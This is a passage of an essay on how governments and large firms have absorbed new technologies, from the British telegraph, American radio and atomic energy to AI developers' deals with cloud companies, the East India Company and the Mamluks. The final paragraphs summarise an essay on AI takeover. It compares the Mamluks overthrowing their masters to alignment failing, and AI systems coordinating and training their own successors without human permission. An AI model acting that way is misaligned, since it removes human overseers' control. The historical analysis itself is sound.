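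This arrangement lasted about twenty years. In 1865 the main companies agreed on common prices and dropped their cheap flat rate. Chambers of commerce campaigned for a public takeover, as did newspapers, which disliked the news service the companies sold them. Frank Scudamore, a Post Office official, drew up the plan and estimated that the takeover would cost £2.5 million.

The companies refused the government's first offer of their paid-up capital, an arbitrator's valuation of their future growth, and an extra sum for the compulsory sale. Ricardo Photo Album's *The Government and the Telegraphs* reproduces one company's protest that the government would force it to sell and then appoint the arbitrator who set the price. But once the bill had passed its second reading and gone to a committee, the companies "became much more amenable to reason", as a minister put it in Hansard, and settled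 for twenty times their annual net profits. The UK Parliament's *Telegraph Act 1868* also let companies force the Postmaster General to buy them in certain circumstances, so the smaller ones did not have to fear competing against the Post Office.

In July 1869 the Postmaster General, Lord Hartington, told the Commons how much it would cost to buy out the telegraph companies. According to Hansard, they had claimed £7,036,037, and after checking their accounts he would pay them £5,715,047, including about £5.2 million for twenty years' profits. The Post Office planned to increase the number of places with a telegraph from 1,882 to 3,776. Hartington also asked for a legal monopoly, because a private rival could undercut the Post Office on the busiest lines without serving small towns. Parliament agreed, and the Post Office took over the inland telegraph on 5 February 1870.

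The owners were paid very well. According to Hansard, compensation for the Magnetic, one of the two main companies, was £1,243,000. Some of the companies' staff received annuities, and Cooke and Wheatstone were knighted. But the owners had no further say in the telegraph, so this was closer to seizure than to co-optation, although owners are rarely paid so well in a seizure.

The Post Office doubled the number of places it served and lost a great deal of money. Scudamore had forgotten to allow for the railway companies, which owned the land along the tracks where most of the wires ran. They wanted compensation and kept the right to send free messages, which grew from 97,000 in 1871 to 1.6 million in 1891. By 1876 the total cost of purchase and expansion had passed £10 million. Hartington had forecast a surplus of £44,000 to £78,000 a year after interest, but in 1900–01 the service lost about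 £238,000 before interest. Much of the loss was a political choice, because ministers kept prices low, let newspapers send telegrams for very little, and put a telegraph in post offices where it could never pay for itself.

The United States began with a publicly owned telegraph and gave it up. Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office* (2026) recounts that Congress paid $30,000 in 1843 for Samuel Morse's line from Washington to Baltimore, which passed to the Post Office Department. The postmaster general, Cave Johnson, warned Congress against leaving such a powerful instrument in private hands, but Congress would not pay to extend the line, and the department leased it out in 1847. By 1866 Western Union, a private company, had bought its last national competitors. The government took over every telephone and telegraph line in August 1918, during the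 First World War, but rates rose, the public turned against the arrangement, and the government returned the lines to their owners a year later.

### Radio: licences and a company made to order

Guglielmo Marconi's British company set up an American subsidiary in 1899. By the First World War it dominated commercial radio in the United States, which mostly meant Morse code between ships and the shore. The US Navy also used radio, and its officers complained that amateurs were drowning out naval signals. Congress required large passenger ships to carry radio from 1911. After the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, Congress required every transmitting station to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. It also reserved some wavelengths for the government and allowed the president to take over stations in wartime.

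Licensing barely constrained the owners, since the Secretary had no real power to refuse a licence. The wartime clause mattered much more. When the United States entered the First World War on 6 April 1917, President Woodrow Wilson put commercial stations under the Navy, and the government shut down amateur stations. The Navy promised to protect manufacturers against patent suits, so for the first time they could use each other's inventions in the same set. The Navy also bought many of American Marconi's stations.

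After the war the Navy Secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to make naval control permanent, and Congress refused. Naval officers still did not want long-distance radio to go back to a British-controlled company. In the spring of 1919 the manufacturer General Electric was about to sell Marconi the best long-distance transmitter available. The officers asked it not to, and General Electric set up an American company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over American Marconi's business that autumn. American Marconi's shareholders received shares in RCA, and General Electric bought out the British parent, which could hardly refuse while the Navy still held its subsidiary's stations. RCA's rules limited foreigners to a fifth of its shares and allowed a naval officer to attend board meetings without a vote.

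The Navy thus put an American company in charge of long-distance radio without a new law or government ownership. But RCA and its large shareholders pooled their patents so completely that the Justice Department sued them as a monopoly in 1930. General Electric and Westinghouse had to give up their stakes in RCA in 1932.

Regular radio broadcasting to the public began in 1920, which Congress had not foreseen when it legislated on radio in 1912. Courts held in 1923 that the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse a licence because the airwaves were crowded, and in 1926 that he could not hold a station to its assigned wavelength. Stations then moved to whatever wavelength they liked and interfered with each other, and many broadcasters asked for regulation. The Radio Act of 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission that could refuse licences and had to judge whether a station served the "public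 interest, convenience, or necessity". Licences lasted three years at most, and a station had to give up any claim to own its frequency. Broadcasters kept their stations and advertising income, but the government could now deny them the frequencies they depended on.

### Atomic energy: procurement, secrecy and ownership

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt received it in October, and the government's first grant for the research was $6,000. Ronalds had also approached his government before any business was interested, but the war in Europe strengthened Szilard and Einstein's case.

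The Army took charge of the American atomic bomb programme in 1942. Its Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and companies and universities did most of the work under contract. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The government generally insisted on owning the resulting patents. Enrico Fermi and his former colleagues in Italy, who had patented a method of slowing neutrons in the 1930s, waited until 1953 for a settlement of $300,000.

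When the war ended, Congress had to decide who would own what the Manhattan Project had built. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against a bill that they thought would leave the military in control, and they largely won. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over on 1 January 1947. The commission owned all fissile material and the plants that produced it, though contractors went on running many of them. Inventors could no longer hold patents on atomic weapons. Under a rule lawyers call "born secret", any information about making weapons or fissile material was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even a private citizen, unless the commission released it.

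The government co-opted the scientists by giving them status, money and a hearing while keeping the power to overrule them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee, which in 1949 advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. President Harry Truman ordered work on the bomb a few months later. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, which ended his influence on nuclear policy.

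The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 partly reversed the state monopoly on nuclear technology. It let private companies build and own reactors under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, while the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Companies were slow to accept, partly because no insurer would cover the full cost of a serious accident. In 1957 Congress capped their liability and promised up to $500 million of government cover per accident. The 1954 act also made the commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics thought it regulated safety badly, and in 1974 Congress voted to abolish it and give the two jobs to different agencies.

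### What each instrument requires

These governments used six instruments between them, often several at once.

| Instrument | Example | What the state must know | Must it run the technology? | What it must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Printing, 1557 | Who practises the trade | No, the members do | Legal privileges that the trade wants |
| Licence | Radio, 1912 and 1927; reactors, 1954 | Who is using the technology, with or without permission | No, but it needs staff who can judge applicants | Something every user needs, such as a frequency |
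| Procurement | Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | What to order, and whether it works | No, contractors do | Money, and materials that contractors cannot get elsewhere |
| Purchase | Telegraph, 1870 | What the business earns, and what else it depends on | Yes, soon after the sale | A credible threat to force a sale or compete |
| Secrecy | Atomic energy, 1946 | What there is to hide, before rivals learn it | Not always, but it must vet those who do | The jobs, clearances and sites of people who know |
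| Public ownership | Telegraph after 1870; atomic plants after 1946 | What the service should do, and what it costs | Yes, with its own staff or contractors | A legal monopoly, or private firms will take the profitable parts |

Officials can know that a capability exists without recognising what it is good for, as the Admiralty did with Ronalds's telegraph. Congress knew about radio in 1912, but it restricted amateurs to wavelengths of 200 metres and below because experts thought those wavelengths almost useless. In 1923 amateurs used them for two-way contact across the Atlantic.

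A state that lacks a skill can bring in people who have it. The Post Office took on many of the telegraph companies' staff. Neither the Army nor anyone else had made plutonium, but the Army could contract DuPont, which knew how to build large chemical plants. Procurement requires the least skill from the state itself, although an agency that relies on contractors for long enough may lose the ability to judge their work.

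The most important factor seems to be whether the state controls something the owners need. The stationers wanted a privilege that only the Crown could give. Marconi wanted its stations back, and the reactor companies needed fuel and accident cover. Where the state lacked such control, it paid heavily, as when the Post Office paid the railway companies for access to their land. The owners' need can also fade after the deal. Charters worked much less well with the East India Company once it had its own army and revenues. The state also has to want the capability enough to pay for it, which is why the first American telegraph line went to a private operator.

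Governments are now trying several of these instruments on AI companies, but it is less clear what these companies need that only a state can supply.

### Evasion and lost inventions

Printers, broadcasters and spies found ways around these controls. In 1588 and 1589, soon after the Star Chamber had confined printing to London and the universities, Puritans writing under the name Martin Marprelate published pamphlets mocking the bishops. They moved their press from house to house around the country, and the authorities took about a year to seize it.

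In 1930 the Federal Radio Commission refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor who used his station to advertise goat-gland transplants as a cure for impotence. He then built another station just across the border in Mexico and broadcast back into the United States, eventually with far more power than American rules normally allowed.

Atomic secrets leaked too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested its own in 1949. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had worked it out mostly from public sources, and the government dropped the case after others published similar material.

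No private group has built an atomic bomb. Secrecy only delayed other governments, which had their own physicists, but control over uranium, plutonium and the plants that process them seems to have kept private groups out. Controls on printing and radio were far easier to escape because people could move a press in a cart or take a transmitter across a river.

Lost innovation is harder to measure, since nobody can see the inventions that a monopoly prevented. The British telephone is the best evidence. In 1880 a court ruled that a telephone was legally a telegraph, so the Post Office's monopoly covered telephones, which did not exist when Parliament created the monopoly. Private telephone companies needed a Post Office licence and had to pay it a tenth of their income. Critics accused the Post Office of holding the telephone back to protect its large investment in the telegraph. It bought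 out the last large private company in 1912. By 1914 the United States had about ten telephones for every hundred people and Britain had fewer than two. Americans were richer and had a less convenient postal service, so the monopoly probably explains only part of the gap.

Under the monopoly, one official could also block an idea. By 1887 the English physicist Oliver Heaviside had worked out how to reduce distortion on long telephone lines by adding inductance, in practice with coils of wire fitted along the line. He could not interest the Post Office, whose chief electrician, William Preece, had a long-running feud with him. American engineers put the idea into use around 1900. In a market with several telephone companies, Heaviside might have taken his idea to another one.

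### When the industry shapes the rules

A regulated industry may end up directing its regulator. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually want regulation, obtain it, and have it "designed and operated primarily for \[their\] benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate it with him.

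His argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry can use this power to get cash subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products, or fix prices. Keeping out competitors is often worth more than cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms that take a share of it. In the United States, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with this because each loses only a little and has no reason to study the details. The industry gains a lot and can reward politicians with votes and money.

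Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. If the limits reflected economic interests, they should be looser where many farmers owned trucks and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, on which trucks competed weakly. He found both patterns. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. He admitted that his results on occupational licensing were much weaker. More than half of the relationships he looked for within individual occupations were not statistically significant.

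Stigler's critics mostly object to how far he generalised. A reply in ProMarket, the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists his words "as a rule" as the first of the article's five core weaknesses, since readers can easily think of regulations that industries did not ask for. His colleague Sam Peltzman took a more moderate view, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises: a rule can benefit the public and still protect large firms, because they can afford to comply with it. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs a big company relatively less than a small one, and the American banking reforms of 2010 helped drive many small banks out of business.

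Printing fits Stigler's theory well, because the stationers asked for their monopoly and used it to keep others out. American radio fits it fairly well after 1927. The Federal Radio Commission gave most of the strongest channels to stations that belonged to the national networks or carried their programmes, and the number of college stations fell by more than half within a few years. The telegraph companies fought the government's takeover, though they sold at a very good price. The theory does not explain the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, because there was no private atomic industry to ask for it. It is more useful for the years after 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission needed companies to build reactors.

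An industry's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence about whether the industry or the state will end up in charge. The stationers had wanted their charter for at least fifteen years before the Crown granted it, but the Crown still burned books they had licensed.

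## How do large firms absorb new technologies, and has it worked with AI?

Unlike a government, a large firm cannot force an inventor to sell. But it usually has the other things a business needs, such as factories, a sales force and customers who trust its name. These are complementary assets, like the coal and building land that Britain's landowners held when industry needed them. Teece (1986) argued in *Profiting from technological innovation* that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit may go to the owners of such assets rather than to the inventor.

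The British company EMI, better known for its records, began selling the CAT scanner in the United States in 1973. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield had developed the machine, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. Teece recounts in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* that EMI lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight. Competitors such as General Electric had an advantage because they already sold and serviced X-ray machines in American hospitals.

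Teece's argument applies less when a patent or trade secret keeps imitators out, because the inventor then has time to build or rent whatever else it needs. Universal Oil Products, for example, could profit by licensing its refining processes to oil companies. Teece thought such strong protection was the exception. The argument also depends on the kind of asset. Inventors can rent general-purpose assets, such as the equipment in a running-shoe factory, on ordinary terms, but the owner of a specialised asset, which has to fit the invention, can ask for much more. Timing matters too. Complementary assets matter little while several designs are still competing, and become critical once one design wins and companies start to compete on price and volume.

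### Typesetters and disk drives

Typesetting, the arrangement of text for printing, fits Teece's argument well. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) follows the makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990. A student guide to the paper, Study Smart's *19 important questions on Tripsas (1997)*, lists three waves of radical change: photographic typesetting in 1949, cathode-ray tubes in 1965 and lasers in 1976. Newcomers displaced the established firms in only one wave, although the established firms' machines were slower in all three.

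Wu, Wan and Levinthal (2014), in *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms*, note that the established typesetter makers invested at least as much as the newcomers, but their engineers kept reusing the design of the previous generation. Their typeface libraries saved them, because customers wanted the typefaces on any machine and rivals found them hard to copy. Their specialised factories helped for only one generation, and their sales networks mattered less once offices began buying typesetters. In a 2021 interview, UC Santa Barbara's *How Firms Adapt To Technology*, Tripsas calls the typefaces a buffer that gave the firms time to adapt. Adobe, whose software helped to create desktop publishing, licensed its fonts from Mergenthaler Linotype, and some of them dated from the 1800s.

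The same assets can also lead a firm to the wrong version of a new technology. The National Cash Register Company bought an early computer maker in 1953 to get into electronics. The maker's computer used binary arithmetic, which suited scientists but, a senior engineer recalled, "scared our salesmen", so National Cash Register had it redesigned around decimal numbers. Polaroid, which went bankrupt in 2001, was spending 42 percent of its research budget on digital imaging by 1989, but it wanted a digital camera that would print on its instant film. Wu and his co-authors treat such choices as rational. A firm may prefer a weaker technology that keeps its valuable assets useful, while a newcomer has no such assets to protect and picks the better one.

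Incumbents did worse in disk drives. IBM began work on them in the 1950s. Of the 138 firms that had entered the industry by 1990, 103 failed. New firms took the lead in four of its six product generations. Christensen, in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), explains that the leading makers were good at developing what their biggest customers asked for. Those customers had no use for the first small drives, which held too little data. Newcomers sold them to makers of smaller computers and improved them until they were good enough for the big customers as well.

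Christensen also found that, given the same components, established firms designed drives as efficiently as newcomers did. Yet the established drive makers mostly lost, while the established typesetter firms mostly survived despite building inferior machines. The most likely reason is that typefaces kept their value on the new machines, whereas close relationships with mainframe buyers didn't help firms sell drives for desktop computers. Christensen later developed this history into the theory of disruptive innovation, which has greatly influenced managers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* notes that researchers have seldom tested the theory and that the original work rested mainly on disk drives.

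Buying a newcomer did not reliably help. Xerox bought the drive maker Shugart in 1977 for $40 million, steered it into a new kind of drive that never made a profit, and closed it in 1985. Quantum, which had missed the 5.25-inch generation, bought the rest of a partly owned subsidiary that made 3.5-inch drives, and the subsidiary's executives took over Quantum, much as Jobs came to run Apple after it bought NeXT. In 1989 Seagate, a start-up of the previous decade, bought the drive business of Control Data, one of the old leaders. Christensen and most of the industry think the purchase saved Seagate.

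### When start-ups sell

Biotechnology start-ups mostly chose to work with the established drug companies. By 1997, more than half of newly approved drugs in the United States drew on biotechnology, but none of the ten largest independent drug companies had started as a biotechnology firm. Seven of the ten had been among the top fifteen in 1973.

Gans, Hsu and Stern (2002), in *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?*, asked why start-ups in some industries license their inventions, form alliances or sell themselves, while those in other industries compete with established firms. Both sides can gain from a deal, which avoids a price war and the cost of building a second factory or sales force. But an inventor has to show the idea to sell it, and the buyer may then copy it. Gans and his co-authors therefore expected more deals where patents protect the idea, where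 the two sides can easily find each other and bargain, and where entering the market alone is expensive.

The study covered start-ups that had already brought a product to market. In an early version, with 118 projects, just over a third had earned money by licensing or had sold the company. The share was above half in biotechnology and about a fifth in industrial equipment. Projects with a patent were 23 percentage points more likely to end in such a deal. Better inventions probably don't explain the difference, because their owners would be expected to go it alone more often, and patent holders did so less often. The sample is small, though, and leaves out every start-up that failed before it had anything to sell.

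Some firms buy an invention to keep it off the market. Questcor had a monopoly on a hormone drug for infantile spasms, and in 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor, which it did not develop. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) tried to measure how common this is by tracking more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies for about twenty-five years, including after a project changed hands. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had or was developing a drug that treated the same kind of disease by the same mechanism.

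Projects bought by a company with an overlapping product were 23.4 percent less likely to show continued development than projects that went to other buyers, though the two groups had not differed before the purchase. The drop was concentrated among the buyers with the most to lose, which had few competitors and years left on their own patents. These purchases also clustered just below the price at which American law requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities. The buyers do not seem to have wanted the staff, since only 22 percent of the inventors ended up working for them.

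Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of acquisitions in their sample were of this kind, or 46 to 63 a year. They infer the motive from the pattern. They also acknowledge that the effect on society is unclear, because the hope of selling to a large company may encourage people to found start-ups. Such an acquisition is still an effective way for an incumbent to deal with a new capability, because the incumbent keeps its position without having to learn anything.

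### The cloud companies and the AI developers

AI developers only partly meet the conditions for a deal. Patents do little to protect a language model, which favours competing. But training one takes so much computing that building everything alone is extremely expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic take money and computing from the large cloud companies and also compete with them for customers.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. In return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, with a share of its revenue and a licence to its technology. It had no seat on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft learned of it only shortly before the public did. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly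 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Microsoft had no formal power to overrule the board, but its offer made the dismissal very hard to uphold. The employees' loyalty to Altman probably mattered at least as much.

The contract has since given OpenAI more freedom. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI, then worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI's nonprofit kept the right to appoint the board. Under a revision of April 2026, Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud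 competitor, had by then agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, never depended as heavily on one company. Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024, and Google about $3 billion by early 2025. Court filings showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic but had no votes or board seat. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion, and up to $20 billion more later, while Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. The same month Google committed $10 billion, and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met certain targets. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia had also agreed to invest in late 2025. A trust whose members hold no shares in Anthropic can choose a majority of the company's board.

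In Teece's terms, computing power has turned out to be a less specialised asset than it first appeared. It is scarce, and moving a model from one company's chips to another's takes work, but several large sellers compete to provide it. The cloud companies can therefore charge a lot for it but cannot dictate what OpenAI or Anthropic does.

### Hiring the founders

Smaller developers had less bargaining power. In 2024 and 2025 several of them made unusual deals in which a large company hired their leaders and paid for a technology licence or a minority stake, without acquiring the start-up. Most of the prices come from press reports.

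| Start-up | Buyer and date | Reported price | Who moved | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (chatbot) | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Two of three founders and most of the staff | A small company selling to businesses |
| Adept (AI agents) | Amazon, June 2024 | $330 million | Chief executive and about two-thirds of the staff | About a third of the staff |
| Character.AI (companion chatbots) | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and some researchers | The app and most of the staff |
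| Scale (training data) | Meta, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49 percent, without votes | Chief executive and a small group | The data business |
| Windsurf (coding tool) | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | The product and most of the staff |

Speed was probably one attraction of these deals. A full takeover at these prices would normally have required notifying the American antitrust authorities and waiting. Buyers of drug projects had also avoided review, by staying under the threshold. The British competition authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger anyway, but cleared it. The buyers wanted to use the start-ups' people, so these were not killer acquisitions in the usual sense, though the start-ups' independent plans mostly ended.

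The buyers gained the final say over the people they hired. Inflection's Mustafa Suleyman became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, but in March 2026 Microsoft's chief executive took the Copilot assistant away from him and left him to concentrate on models. Google also kept control of DeepMind, a London laboratory it bought in 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, which Google refused in 2021. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its own AI laboratory and put Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, in charge of both, which gives him a great deal of influence within Google.

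Scale shows a limit of this method. OpenAI, a customer, wound down its work with Scale after Meta bought its stake. Scale was valuable partly because it worked for everyone, and Meta could not acquire that part of its value by buying a stake.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 is little evidence of who can overrule whom after an acquisition, since Elon Musk already controlled both companies. It mainly gave xAI, the developer of the Grok models, access to a much larger company's money. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is a more ordinary example of a large firm absorbing a new technology. Cursor made a popular coding tool but had no leading model of its own. The tool ran largely on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both begun selling coding tools themselves. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with computing power and obtained an option to buy it for $60 billion, and later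 in the year it bought the company. The purchase brought Cursor's customers together with xAI's model, which too few programmers were using, and gave Musk the final say over both companies.

### Have the large firms absorbed AI?

Cursor's position suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are already incumbents to the companies that build on their models. Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. OpenAI has bought start-ups, including the device company io for about $6.5 billion in 2025. The two developers' revenue supports the same view. Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and passed $30 billion in April 2026. OpenAI's was above $20 billion at the end of 2025. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, the two together reached $100 billion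 by July 2026. They are no longer small next to Microsoft, which had revenue of $282 billion in its 2025 financial year. But Microsoft made over $100 billion in profit that year, while the two developers have had to keep raising money.

Google is the best evidence that large firms have absorbed AI. Its researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, but it released no public chatbot until after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, perhaps partly because a chatbot threatened its search advertising. Its first attempt, Bard, was weaker than ChatGPT. Google's data centres, its own chips and the billions of people using its search engine and phones gave it time to catch up, a buffer like the one the typesetter firms had. In January 2026, Apple chose Google's Gemini models for Siri. Microsoft and Amazon own large stakes in the leading independent developers and sell them computing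 power, so they profit even when their own models lose to competitors' models. Most leaders of the promising smaller developers now work for a large company.

The opposing argument is that the cloud companies can share in the profits from AI without controlling it. Teece's theory is about who makes money from an invention, and the cloud companies have done very well. Similarly, the Grosvenors did well out of London's growth without running its businesses. Microsoft's rights over OpenAI have weakened with each new contract, and Google's 14 percent stake in Anthropic came without voting rights. OpenAI and Anthropic deal directly with their own customers and decide what to build.

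The second argument is stronger for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the first is stronger for nearly everyone else. The large firms would have real control over these two companies only if they could credibly threaten to withhold computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could probably do that together, but they compete for these contracts, and a developer that lost one supplier would move its work to the others, at some cost and delay.

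## When has absorption failed, or handed power to the newcomer?

An incumbent can fail to absorb a newcomer in three ways. It can let the newcomer in and end up taking orders from it, which is capture. It can reject the new capability because its own members would lose rank by adopting it. Or the newcomer can win before the two sides reach a bargain. The East India Company is the most useful case of capture because two governments tried to control it and only one succeeded.

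### One company, two governments

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on the last day of 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. To trade in India, it also needed permission from the Mughal emperors. In 1717 one of them let it trade in Bengal free of customs duty in return for 3,000 rupees a year. Bengal was among the empire's richest provinces. By the middle of the eighteenth century its governors, the nawabs, ran it as their own and had largely stopped sending its revenue to Delhi.

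In 1757 the nawab went to war with the Company and lost the battle of Plassey, mainly because the Company's commander, Robert Clive, had persuaded one of the nawab's generals to stand aside and then replace him as nawab. The new nawab gave Clive £234,000. The Company soon replaced this nawab with Mir Qasim, who turned against it and allied with the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the emperor, Shah Alam II.

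*Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative* recounts that the Company's troops defeated all three at Buxar on 23 October 1764. The emperor, Shah Alam, then sent the victorious commander a robe he had worn himself. On 12 August 1765 he issued a decree giving the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, as a "free gift". Both gestures were normal Mughal practice. A man who accepted the emperor's robe became his servant, and a *diwan* was an imperial official, so on paper the Company now collected taxes for the emperor it had defeated.

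The emperor had good reasons to make this gift. The Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year and a district around Allahabad to live on, when he had been getting almost nothing from Bengal and had no army that could take it back. But the gift also gave the Company a large income that did not depend on trade, which it had lacked. Clive told the directors in London to expect a clear gain of about £1.65 million a year. William Bolts, a former Company merchant turned fierce critic, printed the follow-up agreement of 16 August, reproduced in eCampusOntario's *Treaty Text*, under an accurate heading about "new modelling the affairs of the Company". The revenue paid for an army of Indian soldiers under British officers, which in turn protected the revenue, and the Company needed nothing more from the emperor to keep either.

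In 1772 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam moved to Delhi under the protection of the Marathas, the East India Company's main rivals. In response, the governor of Bengal, Warren Hastings, stopped the Company's payments to him and sold the Allahabad district to the ruler of Awadh. In 1803 the Company's army took Delhi, and the emperor began living on a Company pension. The Company kept his name on its coins until 1835 because it still had some influence with Indian princes.

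For a while Parliament looked no better placed to control the Company. Many MPs owned its stock, and men who had made fortunes in India were buying seats in the Commons. Clive was an MP himself, and when the Commons investigated his gains in 1773, it ended by praising his "great and meritorious services". But by then the Company was close to bankruptcy. A famine in Bengal had killed well over a million people by most estimates, the army cost more than anyone had planned, and the directors had been paying dividends they could not afford. A credit crisis in 1772 left them no option but to ask the government for a loan. Ministers lent £1.4 million and passed an Act that gave Parliament a role in the Company's affairs.

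| Act | What Parliament took | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | The naming of the first governor-general and council; sight of letters from India about revenue and war | Its trading monopoly and the daily government of its territories |
| 1784 | Power for a board of ministers to rewrite the Company's orders on government, war and revenue | Its trade, and the right to fill most posts in India |
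| 1813 | The monopoly of trade with India | The monopoly of trade with China and in tea |
| 1833 | All its remaining trade | The government of India on the Crown's behalf, and a guaranteed £630,000 a year for shareholders |
| 1858 | The government of India, and the army | The shareholders' income, until the Company dissolved in 1874 |

Parliament won because the Company's people still wanted things from Britain, even though the Company had far more soldiers in India than Britain could have sent. The Company's monopoly ran for a fixed term, usually twenty years, so the directors had to ask Parliament to renew it. They also borrowed from Parliament. The Mughal emperor had no such leverage, since his grant to the Company had no end date and he lived on the Company's money. The Royal Navy guarded the sea route that the Company's trade and officers depended on. Most of the officers meant to retire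 to Britain, where they had families and property and where a court could reach them. Parliament impeached Hastings and tried him for seven years, and no Mughal court could have done anything comparable to Clive. The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795, but any governor who hoped to come home rich had to take the possibility of a trial seriously.

Parliament also had allies inside Britain. Merchants in Liverpool, Glasgow and Bristol wanted a share of the Indian trade and campaigned hard against the monopoly before 1813. The shareholders got a generous settlement each time, which made it easier for them to give way.

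Even so, absorbing the Company took eighty-five years. In 1783 the Commons passed a more ambitious bill, which would have handed the Company's appointments to commissioners named by Parliament. The bill then brought down the government that had proposed it, after the Company campaigned against it and George III told peers to vote it down. The last Act came only after much of the Company's Indian army had mutinied in 1857. Throughout those decades the Company kept conquering territory, often against instructions from London, and Parliament generally kept the territory. Parliament therefore had final authority over the Company long before it had much control over what happened in India, and the people who lived there had no say under the Company or Parliament.

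### Slave soldiers

The Company came to Bengal from outside. The sultans of Egypt bought and trained the men who overthrew them.

From the ninth century, Muslim rulers who distrusted their own relatives and tribal allies bought boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea and raised them as cavalry. The Arabic word for such a soldier, *mamluk*, means "owned". The boys converted to Islam and spent years learning to fight on horseback, and then their masters freed them and gave them income from land. Al-Salih Ayyub, who ruled Egypt in the 1240s, bought about a thousand and housed them together on an island in the Nile. He died in November 1249, during a French invasion. His widow, a former slave herself, hid his death while the commanders ran the war, and the mamluks helped defeat the French and capture their king. Al-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived and began to replace his father's officers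 with his own, and on 2 May 1250 the mamluks killed him.

The slave soldiers ruled Egypt, and later Syria, until 1517. As *Mamluk Survival in Ottoman Egypt* describes, they kept importing slaves for the army, and the ablest rose to administer the state. A rule that only former slaves could join the top military ranks mostly kept out freeborn Egyptians, including the mamluks' own sons.

A recent essay on AI takeover treats this as a precedent. It compares the mamluks' training to "alignment", the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. In its account, the training worked for years but failed during a wartime succession, when the state was weak and the mamluks thought their positions were at risk. The sultans had required that a mamluk's land return to the state when he died and barred his sons from succeeding him. These rules stopped any one family from building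 up power but did not stop the mamluks from acting together. Once in charge, the mamluks controlled the buying and training of their successors, which the essay likens to AI systems that could reproduce and train themselves without human permission. It adds that the mamluks did not need extraordinary intelligence, because they were better at their jobs than anyone else and could coordinate in a crisis.

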